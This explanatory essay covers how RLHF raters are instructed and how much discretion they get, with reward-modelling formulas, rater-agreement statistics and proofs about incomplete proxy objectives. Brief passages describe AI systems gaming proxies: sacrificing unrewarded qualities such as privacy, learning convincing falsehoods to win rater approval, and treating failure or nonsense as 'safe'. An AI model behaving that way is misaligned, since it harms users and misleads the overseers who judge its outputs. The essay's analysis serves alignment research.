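# Vague Rater Instructions and the Values Raters Bring to AI Training

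## How raters are instructed and what is left to them

Companies that build AI chat models train them partly on people's judgments of quality. A rater (also called an annotator, labeler or crowdworker in research papers) reads a prompt and two answers written by a model, then marks the better one. Tens of thousands of these choices then shape how the model answers everyone else. Some raters work from an instruction manual, while others get little more than a sentence of instructions.

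An open instruction, such as "choose the more helpful answer", gives raters a goal but lets them decide what it means. Detailed instructions define the goal, rank competing criteria and give examples. Researchers disagree about which is better for training. Open instructions may let raters reward good qualities that designers did not think to write down, but they may also fill the training data with raters' personal tastes and biases.

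### From a choice to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it. They began with GPT-3, a model that predicts the next word of internet text, and trained it to imitate good answers that raters had written to about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36) and used them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

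The first model then trained on about 31,000 prompts with no raters involved. It wrote an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting far from its starting point, because a model optimized too hard for a learned score ends up exploiting the score's mistakes. Apart from the written examples, the finished model learns the raters' opinions only through this single score.

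The link between choices and scores is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. If the two answers have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. The designers fit the reward model by adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. The loss for each comparison is −log P(the choice made), so it is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

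The formula assumes that each answer has a single score, the same for every rater, whatever mix of accuracy, tone and length went into it. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The formula also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Under these assumptions, a split vote can only mean that the two scores are close. If 75% of choices go to A, the fitted gap is about 1.1 points, whether every rater wavers and picks A three times in four or three quarters of the raters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B.

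### Three sets of instructions

What the scores measure depends on what the raters thought they were judging. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert wrote about the most open instructions on record, a short sheet called *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, dated June 2023. It defines the helpful answer as the one "you personally find more useful." Raters compare two answers on a slider that runs from 1 (A much better) to 8 (B much better). The scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees a tie must still favor one answer slightly by choosing 4 or 5. Raters who don't know a topic do some light research or skip the task.

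Lambert warns against answers that break off, merely promise to do what the user asked, or run on into an invented dialogue. The sheet contains nothing about accuracy, tone or safety, or about who the raters were and how they were chosen. Lambert worked partly from OpenAI's much longer InstructGPT guidelines, so the brevity was presumably deliberate.

Anthropic's first large assistant project took a similar approach a year earlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test training techniques without prescribing what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit." Raters chatted with a model and chose between two answers at every turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the better answer, while those working on harmlessness tried to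 provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers could then train the model to avoid.

The team selected raters just as informally. It invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and looked at the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well. It hired others through the freelance site Upwork after similarly light vetting. Raters did not have to agree with the researchers' own choices to stay on.

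Raters had more guidance than "as they see fit" suggests. They could open a page of advanced instructions with worked examples. Under these instructions, they were to reward the kind of help a friend or subject expert would give, prefer a polite refusal when a request was badly inappropriate, and never reward a made-up fact. The team also discussed hard cases with its regular raters on Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions included a warning that web links in answers were often fabricated, but Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred answers with dead links anyway.

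OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters more detailed written guidelines. It defined good outputs as helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each term with examples. A helpful answer, for instance, uses clear language, does not ramble, and does not assume that "football" means American football. When these criteria conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually come before helpfulness, but raters should prefer the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical or legal advice.

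These published criteria come from the final evaluations, however. While collecting the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and they kept revising the instructions throughout the project. They also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful," because answering required too much guessing about how somebody would use it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content.

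OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened those who produced training data. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, with a target average score of 6 out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. Once hired, they could ask questions in a shared chat room. This kind of screening partly substitutes for instructions, because people who already make the same choices as the researchers will apply the researchers' standards to cases that no written rule covers.

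Even so, the InstructGPT guidelines do not settle every case. In borderline cases, raters choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is close to Lambert's entire definition. Both documents leave raters discretion to decide which answer is better when the instructions do not, though OpenAI's raters had more rules to apply first.

### Measuring agreement

OpenAI's cutoff of 75% is an agreement rate, the share of cases in which two people choose the same answer. Taken alone, the figure looks more impressive than it is, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for luck:

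kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters choose between two options and pick each equally often, chance agreement is 50%. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which would then give a kappa of (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26. The two sides would reach the same agreement rate if they always agreed on 26% of the cases and flipped coins on the other 74%.

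Chance agreement rises when choices are lopsided. If two raters each independently pick the first answer 90% of the time, they agree by chance in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement rate of 82% gives a kappa of 0. Variants include Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one.

No version of the number shows why people differ. They may want different things from an answer, or, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out, they may hold the same values but interpret "helpful" differently.

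### Instructions in 2025 and 2026

The sheets from 2022 and 2023 are historical cases, and AI companies seldom publish the guidelines they use now. More recent evidence comes from leaks, workers' accounts and the appendices of research papers.

The main source on OpenAI is the news site 404 Media. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT conversations to improve the company's models. Cox's second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), adds that hundreds of contractors on the project rate and critique the answers, checking among other things that they are not too sycophantic and do not present ChatGPT as a person. OpenAI evidently told raters to look for those two faults. Other OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

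Workers elsewhere also describe detailed guidance. A rater on the gig platform Outlier told Nieman Lab in 2025 about scoring real chat histories with a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. For a cover letter, the criteria were grammar, tone and whether the letter drew on the experience in the job description. In a first-person account in The Spinoff from October 2025, a worker described long documents on accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety, followed by an assessment. Onboarding took the writer seven or eight hours and paid US$350.

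Google's raters describe a less orderly process. Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* excerpts Varsha Bansal's September 2025 Guardian investigation of their work. In the excerpt, one worker complains that raters typically get as little information as possible, or guidelines that change too fast to apply consistently. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how typical each arrangement is. Instructions also work only if raters try to follow them. One contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

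The guidelines that research teams publish range from asking raters for their own preference to limiting them to a single criterion. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions did not present more personalization as better. (Ten of them repeated the task three days later and favored the same side 68% of the time.) Raters for *PADMÉ* (2026), which concerns the automatic evaluation of AI agents, judged only one named criterion, even if the winning conversation failed at its task.

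*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) makes the most literal attempt to remove raters' discretion. It paid raters one cent per comparison to balance helpfulness against verbosity according to the vector (0.7071, 0.7071), which weights the two equally. It is hard to see how a person would judge differently if given (0.8, 0.6). These raters were evaluating a method, not supplying training data.

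Between these extremes, careful projects give raters long instructions but deliberately leave them some discretion. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had 16 raters with master's degrees compare long research reports on alignment with the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence. Before starting, raters had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and the team reviewed any batch where agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa) fell below 0.4. The team set no fixed weights for the four qualities because it wanted to learn how people trade them off. Raters used an order of priority only to break ties.

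For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA gave more than 6,400 raters one of the most detailed manuals in print. It has five scales, checkboxes for specific faults, and a rule that the shorter answer wins a tie. Yet the scale that counts most, overall helpfulness, includes a catch-all for "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet."

Some teams use AI graders instead of human raters. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an AI grader scores each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, using a written rubric for each.

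### What an objective leaves out

NVIDIA's catch-all addresses a problem that no list of criteria can rule out. People value many attributes in an answer, such as accuracy, brevity or respect for privacy, and a training signal may respond to only some of them. Its coverage is the share of the attributes that matter to which it responds. Suppose a reward model tracks accuracy and completeness but not privacy. Including a stranger's home address in an answer then raises the score slightly for completeness, with no penalty for the loss of privacy. A weakly trained model may seldom produce such answers, but a strong optimizer, meaning a training process that searches hard for higher scores, will tend to sacrifice privacy wherever doing so raises the score. Theorists have proved that under certain conditions this leaves people worse off.

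Bai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deliberately left out an attribute. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognizing the harmless answer, and assistants trained only on helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful behavior. The researchers knew what was missing, so they could fix the problem by collecting harmlessness data and adding it to the mix. Nobody can deliberately collect data for an unlisted attribute, one that matters but that no designer wrote into the instructions or the objective. Such an attribute can enter the training signal only through the discretion of raters who notice it and care about it.

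## The case for letting raters decide what counts as good

The coverage argument for open instructions is that raters' discretion lets attributes the instructions don't list into the training signal. Raters' choices may be noisy, but supporters think a noisy signal that covers most of what matters is safer than a clean one that covers only part of it.

### Judgments that are easier to make than to explain

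People often recognize a good answer without being able to explain what makes it good. A reader can tell that a condolence letter is cold but struggle to write a rule that separates it from a warm one. Bai and colleagues designed their project around such judgments, expecting human feedback to have its largest advantage where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate." They chose conversation as the task partly because it is familiar. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset.

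The results gave that hope some support. The team tested its reward model on pairs of answers the company had written earlier to compare helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model picked the better answer 86% of the time. Another research team had reported an average human score of 75%. In its three most confident mistakes, the model preferred a misleading answer that sounded thorough to one that honestly admitted ignorance. One of the answers it preferred wrongly said that the US Electoral College has 270 electors and that 250 votes win. But the researchers had named all three qualities in advance, so the test can't show whether raters supplied any others.

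In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) recommend asking raters a broad question, such as "which output is better?", when designers can't reliably outline or check the relevant qualities. A broad question can pick up important behaviors, including "unknown unknowns," without the designer's expectations biasing the data. This matters less for a model that only summarizes fiction, which needs a narrow set of traits that a designer can probably list, than for a general-purpose assistant, which needs many more. Kirk and colleagues also note two drawbacks. A bare preference leaves no record of the rater's reasons, and raters may take shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer.

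### Contracts with gaps

Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem, incomplete contracts, for decades. A seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such a contract to a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior. Designers leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons lawyers leave them in contracts. They can't foresee every situation, working out more terms takes time and money, and some of what they care about is hard to measure or describe clearly. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would have to set the right reward for every possible prompt and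 answer.

People who expect more information later may deliberately leave a contract term open, so that a third party such as a court can fill it in when the facts are known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this among the reasons for leaving rewards incomplete in AI systems generally, and the reasoning extends easily to raters. Whoever writes the guidelines has to imagine what users might ask, while the rater can see an actual request and two answers to it.

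Economics also suggests that adding criteria can make results worse. If a school ties pay to test scores, teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, strongly rewarding an AI system for something measurable can worsen its performance on something that isn't, and designers may do better to weaken the reward or leave it out.

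However, the legal comparison also points to a weakness in the case for open instructions. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it would lead to blame, a bill or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems must learn how a community would judge an action, which they distinguish from learning individual preferences. The question on Lambert's sheet is what raters "personally" find more useful, which is about preferences. Many raters would presumably apply shared norms anyway, but the instruction doesn't require it. Unlike a court, a rater also doesn't hear arguments from both sides or publish reasons.

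### What an incomplete objective costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the mathematical case for coverage. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and true utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Once resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The person gives the machine a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the machine maximizes it within the resource limit.

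If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on a listed attribute, and score higher on the proxy, so the process would not have settled yet.

A floor may be tolerable, so this result alone doesn't prove harm. The main theorem adds the condition that, for every utility level u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy leaves the person at or below any given utility level, however low, if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the set isn't compact, the guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

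Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a version that is easier to check. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is roughly the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on it. The theorem's condition holds if sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, without ever rising, if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if increasing any attribute takes at least some minimum amount of resources. The first requirement amounts to diminishing returns, which is plausible for many attributes of an answer. Once an answer is mostly accurate, more accuracy adds less than it did at the start.

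Their example is a content recommender whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put the first two in the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes, true utility rises, levels off, and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. Because of the early rise, a lightly optimized system can look like a success.

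Two assumptions limit what the theorem implies for chat models. It assumes that optimization runs to the end, which RLHF's penalty on drift is meant to prevent. It also assumes that all the attributes compete for resources. Completeness competes with brevity, but a response can be spelled correctly without losing either, and an omitted attribute might even improve if it tends to accompany a listed one.

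Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person chooses the attributes that matter most in the current state, and the machine optimizes those until the next update. This leaves the person better off after every round if the machine wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast for the person to react. Anthropic's practice of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining about once a week looks somewhat similar. Open instructions would suit this process because raters can penalize a new fault as soon as they see it, without waiting for new guidelines.

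### A budget of 12

A small example shows how much partial coverage can be worth. Suppose a model has 12 units of effort to divide among accuracy, completeness and privacy, and the true value of the result is the sum of their natural logarithms:

V = ln(accuracy) + ln(completeness) + ln(privacy)

With logarithms, each doubling of an attribute adds the same amount, about 0.69, so returns diminish and a near-total lack of any one attribute is disastrous. Privacy has a minimum value of 0.01.

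| What the training signal rewards | Accuracy | Completeness | Privacy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy and completeness only | 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | −1.02 |
| All three, with privacy at a weight of 0.1 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 0.57 | 2.93 |

In the last row, the optimizer maximizes ln(accuracy) + ln(completeness) + 0.1 × ln(privacy), which divides the budget in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.1. Giving privacy a tenth of the weight it should have recovers 76% of the value lost by ignoring it. Even a weight of 0.01 raises the result to 0.76.

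Extra effort adds more value when it goes to a neglected attribute. When privacy is at its floor, extra effort on it adds true value at a rate of 1/0.01, or 100 per unit, compared with 1/5.995, or 0.17, for accuracy. If the signal counts privacy at only a tenth of its value, the rate for privacy is still 10. The optimizer therefore keeps shifting effort into privacy until it has a tenth as much as accuracy. This small weight is enough to prevent most of the damage, which happens just before privacy reaches the floor.

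Even a weak overall preference for privacy among raters would supply that weight. Suppose two answers differ only in privacy, by one unit on the logarithmic scale. If one rater in 20 always picks the more private answer and the other 19 choose at random, that answer wins 52.5% of comparisons, which is a score advantage of 0.1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. One rater in 20 who favored flattery just as consistently would have the same influence.

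This result depends heavily on the logarithms. If square roots replace them, returns still diminish, but having none of an attribute is no longer disastrous. The even split then has a value of 6.00, ignoring privacy gives 5.00, and weighting it at 0.1 gives 5.13, which recovers only 13% of the loss. If value is the plain sum of the three attributes, ignoring privacy does not reduce it at all.

The outcome also depends on the shape of the learned signal. Suppose the true value is logarithmic, as before, but the reward model adds a flat 0.1 points for each unit of privacy. At the floor, another unit of effort adds 0.1 points if spent on privacy and 0.17 if spent on accuracy. The optimizer therefore leaves privacy at the floor, and the result is again −1.02, as if no rater had noticed privacy. A small weight prevents this only if the reward for each additional unit of an attribute rises steeply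 as the attribute becomes scarce. Raters who forgive minor lapses but object strongly to serious ones could produce such a signal.

A proxy that gives some weight to every attribute can still lead to a bad result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that leave attributes out, and Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, suggested also studying proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than what people value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) considered a bounded set of possible states. They proved that for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that rewards every attribute ranks that state highest. This is true even of the one people like least among these states. Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction,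 yet gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In the budget example, weights of 1, 0.001 and 0.001 give a true value of −6.37, much worse than omitting privacy. Cross and colleagues showed that such proxies exist but did not estimate how often training would produce one.

Giving a little weight to the wrong criterion can also do serious damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a small reward for an intermediate step and a much larger one for reaching its goal. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in a state with little reward, so it gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate step forever. Raters who reward citations because citations usually indicate accuracy could create a similar problem, since a model can produce citations without being accurate.

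### Three conditions

Giving raters discretion improves coverage of an attribute only if they notice it. Most people will spot a stranger's home address in an answer, but few will find a subtle error in a tax calculation, and a rater who never clicks a link can't reward an answer for including one that works.

The two answers also have to differ in the attribute. If both reveal the address, or neither does, the rater's choice gives no information about privacy. Two answers from the same model may well share a fault. Bai and colleagues sometimes took the pair from different models, and late in the project they often ran several models at once, partly hoping to get more varied data.

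Finally, the reward model has to learn the attribute from those choices, and a weight large enough to help in the budget example can be too small for it to learn if the attribute seldom comes up. Suppose privacy differs in one comparison out of every thousand. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons then contains 100 that bear on it, and the one rater in 20 shifts an otherwise even split among them to an expected 52.5 to 47.5. Chance alone often produces a gap that large. It would take about 1,600 such comparisons for the excess to reach two standard deviations. If the more private answers happen to be shorter, the reward model might also learn to reward brevity instead of privacy.

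### Does human feedback answer the older worry?

AI safety writers worried about qualities that instructions fail to list long before modern chatbots existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told a story about someone who wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building. A genie that grants the literal wish might throw her out of the building. The wisher also cared about her health and much else that the wish left out. MIRI's researchers argued that human values are too complex to write down as a formula, and gave this as one reason to expect trouble from advanced AI.

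Barnett (2023) argued in a forum post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that language models had weakened this worry. GPT-4 generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, so people could ask it which outcomes were good and get judgments close to an average person's. On this reading, the complexity of value shows only that a machine has to learn values, because nobody can program them by hand. According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, since an advanced system would understand them anyway. Barnett accepts that GPT-4 doesn't settle whether an AI would care, but says MIRI had described both problems as hard.

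Other forum writers deny that human feedback is an advance. They point out that having a person press a reward button is one of the oldest ideas in reinforcement learning, and that it leaves open what the person should reward. People also make predictable mistakes, so a model trained for their approval may learn to tell convincing falsehoods. Defenders answer that models can be optimized further against learned rewards than against handwritten ones before the results go wrong, and that serious projects work hard to get raters to reward the right things. Their example is WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that searched the web, whose raters had a 17-page manual and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. This may be a good defense of human feedback, but it is awkward for the coverage argument because it relies on careful instructions as well as on raters' own sense of what is good.

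Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much optimization a learned reward has to withstand. Cross and colleagues prove that a learned value function can match the true one almost everywhere and still give its top score to the worst possible state, though they expect most natural candidates to behave far better. For a chat assistant that stays close to the kinds of answers raters have compared, comparisons that cover only some outcomes may well be enough. A system that searches much more widely would need a reward that still works on outcomes no rater has seen.

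## The case against unexplained rater discretion

Critics of open instructions object more to the lack of recorded reasons than to noise in the ratings. Raters help decide how a model will treat millions of people, but nobody asks them to explain their choices. A rater who rewards privacy and a rater who rewards flattery both simply mark one of two answers, so nobody can tell a wise choice from a careless one.

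*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) makes this case most fully. In one example, a user feels tired, can't concentrate and asks for help. A rater who mainly wants to calm the user might choose the answer that promises good health and recommends sleep. A rater who cares most about sending people to experts, and then about accuracy, might choose the one that urges a doctor's visit because the cause could be depression, diabetes or a brain tumor. Both raters hold reasonable principles and rank them differently, but the dataset records only which answer was chosen.

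*Beyond Preferences* (2026) adds that a single choice can rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons, so nobody can reliably infer a principle from it. Buyl and colleagues warn that the result may be a false sense of ethical compliance, which they call "alignment-washing." A company might publish an admirable list of principles while its raters' unrecorded rankings shape what the model does.

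*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the data that Anthropic's raters produced without a fixed definition of harm. Some raters tried to provoke the model by asking about bestiality or violent crime, while one asked what it would write in alphabet soup. Comparisons from all these conversations count equally in training. The auditors then read about 4,200 conversations ending in the answer treated as the harmless choice in the dataset. The model refused or explained the problem in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, the answer was harmless because the model failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and in 43.7% the answer was harmful but less so than the alternative.

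A model trained on such choices could learn that failing is a good way to be safe. Defining harm would have fixed only part of this problem, because a rater shown two bad answers can't choose a good one.

### Raters compared with judges

Judges also apply broad principles to situations that nobody foresaw, and Buyl and colleagues use the comparison to ask what makes discretion acceptable. They start from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or don't, and principles, which someone has to weigh against each other. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" are principles in this sense.

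Legal philosophers accept such weighing under some conditions. Dworkin held that decisions must fit a unified interpretation of the legal system's principles. H. L. A. Hart held that similar cases should be treated similarly, and Joseph Raz argued that the rule of law requires power to be predictable and fair. A rater told to choose the more helpful answer doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. Two raters can judge the same comparison in opposite ways, and a rater with no settled preference can judge it differently from one day to the next.

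Judges and raters differ in the safeguards on their discretion. Judges give reasons and follow precedent, and higher courts can overrule them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes further protections in American law. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behavior, or refuse to apply a provision when the result would be absurd. Government agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations. He and colleagues found hardly any equivalents in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Raters with a one-sentence instruction have even less guidance.

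The lack of review is more serious because raters' judgments spread quickly. A trained model can repeat one across millions of conversations, while legal precedents develop one case at a time, which leaves room for correction. Each rater's choice also looks too minor to question. Raters don't have a judge's standing either. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds it implausible that a lone rater has any authority merely by being a rater. Yet a company that never wrote down what it wanted can still blame its raters for how the model behaves.

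Some projects check their raters' work, so Buyl and colleagues go too far when they compare the whole process to a kangaroo court in which raters have unchecked power. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a safety dataset from the Peking University (PKU) group that later produced the data Buyl and colleagues studied. Raters had to pass a test before the contractor formally hired them, and a quality team reviewed every item against the researchers' standards.

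The same project also had trouble with loose criteria. For the first two weeks, raters judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step. They and the researchers disagreed about how far an answer's harmlessness depends on its being correct, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers concluded that their criteria had been too simple.

### Measuring how raters use discretion

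Buyl and colleagues studied how often written principles settle a comparison, and whether raters follow the principles in those cases. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose raters judged helpfulness and safety separately. PKU-SafeRLHF also includes a single overall preference for each comparison.

Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers borrowed 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The statements include being as helpful as possible, avoiding racist or sexist remarks, and never endorsing conspiracy theories. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o as what they call an oracle. Given a prompt, two answers and one principle, it picked the answer that followed the principle better, or neither. The researchers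 ran every comparison in both orders and dropped those in which GPT-4o chose the same position both times instead of the same answer (0.7% for Anthropic's data and 3% for PKU's).

Each comparison is then a case of consensus, conflict or indifference. Suppose a user asks whom to call in an emergency in the United States, and the two answers are "911" and "You should call the emergency telephone number." The principles favor "911" and none favors the other answer, so this is a consensus. If a user has a headache and the answers are to take an aspirin or to see a doctor, helpfulness favors the aspirin and a principle of referring people to experts favors the doctor, so this is a conflict. If a user asks how to stay healthy and the answers are to eat balanced meals or to exercise regularly, no principle favors either, so this is indifference.

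Raters need discretion when principles conflict or are indifferent. When there is a consensus, the principles already determine the better answer, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against it arbitrary. A rater who preferred the vaguer reply to "911" would be making an arbitrary choice. The measure is

arbitrariness = choices against a consensus / all choices made where there is a consensus

When principles conflict, the researchers count how often the rater sides with each one over each of the others. They use the Bradley-Terry model to turn these counts into one priority score per principle. In this model, each conflict is a contest that the principle with the higher score will probably win.

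Sorting the principles by score gives the rater's order of priority. The researchers compare two orders by the share of pairs of principles ranked differently. This share is 0% for identical orders, about 50% for unrelated ones and 100% for exact opposites. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs.

### What the raters and models chose

In Anthropic's data, the 21 principles were in consensus on 50.7% of comparisons, in conflict on 16.3% and indifferent on 33.0%. In PKU's data, the figures were 39.1%, 13.5% and 47.4%. The principles therefore left the decision to the rater in about half of Anthropic's comparisons and three fifths of PKU's.

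Anthropic's raters went against the consensus in about 345 of the some 1,190 comparisons that had one. That is 28.9% of those comparisons and 15% of the whole test set. Raters who followed the consensus in 42% of cases and chose at random in the other 58% would go against it at about the same rate. PKU's raters went against the consensus in 14.4% of cases when giving an overall preference, 14.0% when judging safety and 20.0% when judging helpfulness.

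PKU's raters also had more guidance, including 19 categories of harm and a rule that an answer free of all of them is safer than one that isn't. Critics of open instructions would predict the lower figures, but the two projects also used different prompts, answers and raters.

When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the lowest to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle was followed or overridden in every conflict. Buyl and colleagues find the low priority of free speech across their results troubling, citing the view of Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, that fundamental rights should take precedence. In this dataset, free speech may have ranked low because their wording of the principle protects even harmful or offensive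 speech, while Anthropic had asked these raters to judge harm alone.

The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, then used those reward models to train two small chat models, based on Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. They also tested three off-the-shelf models from 2024. The "order" columns give the share of pairs of principles that a model ranked differently than the human raters did.

| Who chose | Arbitrary choices, Anthropic data | Arbitrary choices, PKU data | Order differs, Anthropic data | Order differs, PKU data |
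|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (overall preference) | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama chat model before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama chat model after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral chat model before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral chat model after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
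| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. On Anthropic's data, the Llama reward model ranked about 30 of the 210 pairs differently from the raters. The chat models did much worse, and training them on those reward models did not bring them closer to the raters. If this holds generally, critics can also object that even sound judgments by raters may not reach the finished model.

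But the chat model figures are weak evidence for that. Llama went against the consensus more often than chance on Anthropic's data, and Mistral's figure rose from 8% on one dataset to 59% on another. These erratic results may mean that small models are bad at comparing answers. The researchers also asked each model to pick between two existing answers and did not examine what it wrote itself. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a test with two fixed answers can miss a model's tendency to ask a clarifying question, refuse or soften its reply. Razeghi also proves that the possible gap between the results of such a test and one that examines the model's own answers grows with the difference between the fixed answers and the ones the model would write.

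### How much of it is really arbitrary?

GPT-4o scored under 1% for arbitrariness, but it also decided which answer each principle favored, so the score mainly shows that it agrees with itself. For any other rater, "arbitrary" means disagreeing with GPT-4o's reading of the principles. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even judging a single principle, such as rejecting cruelty, can require discretion.

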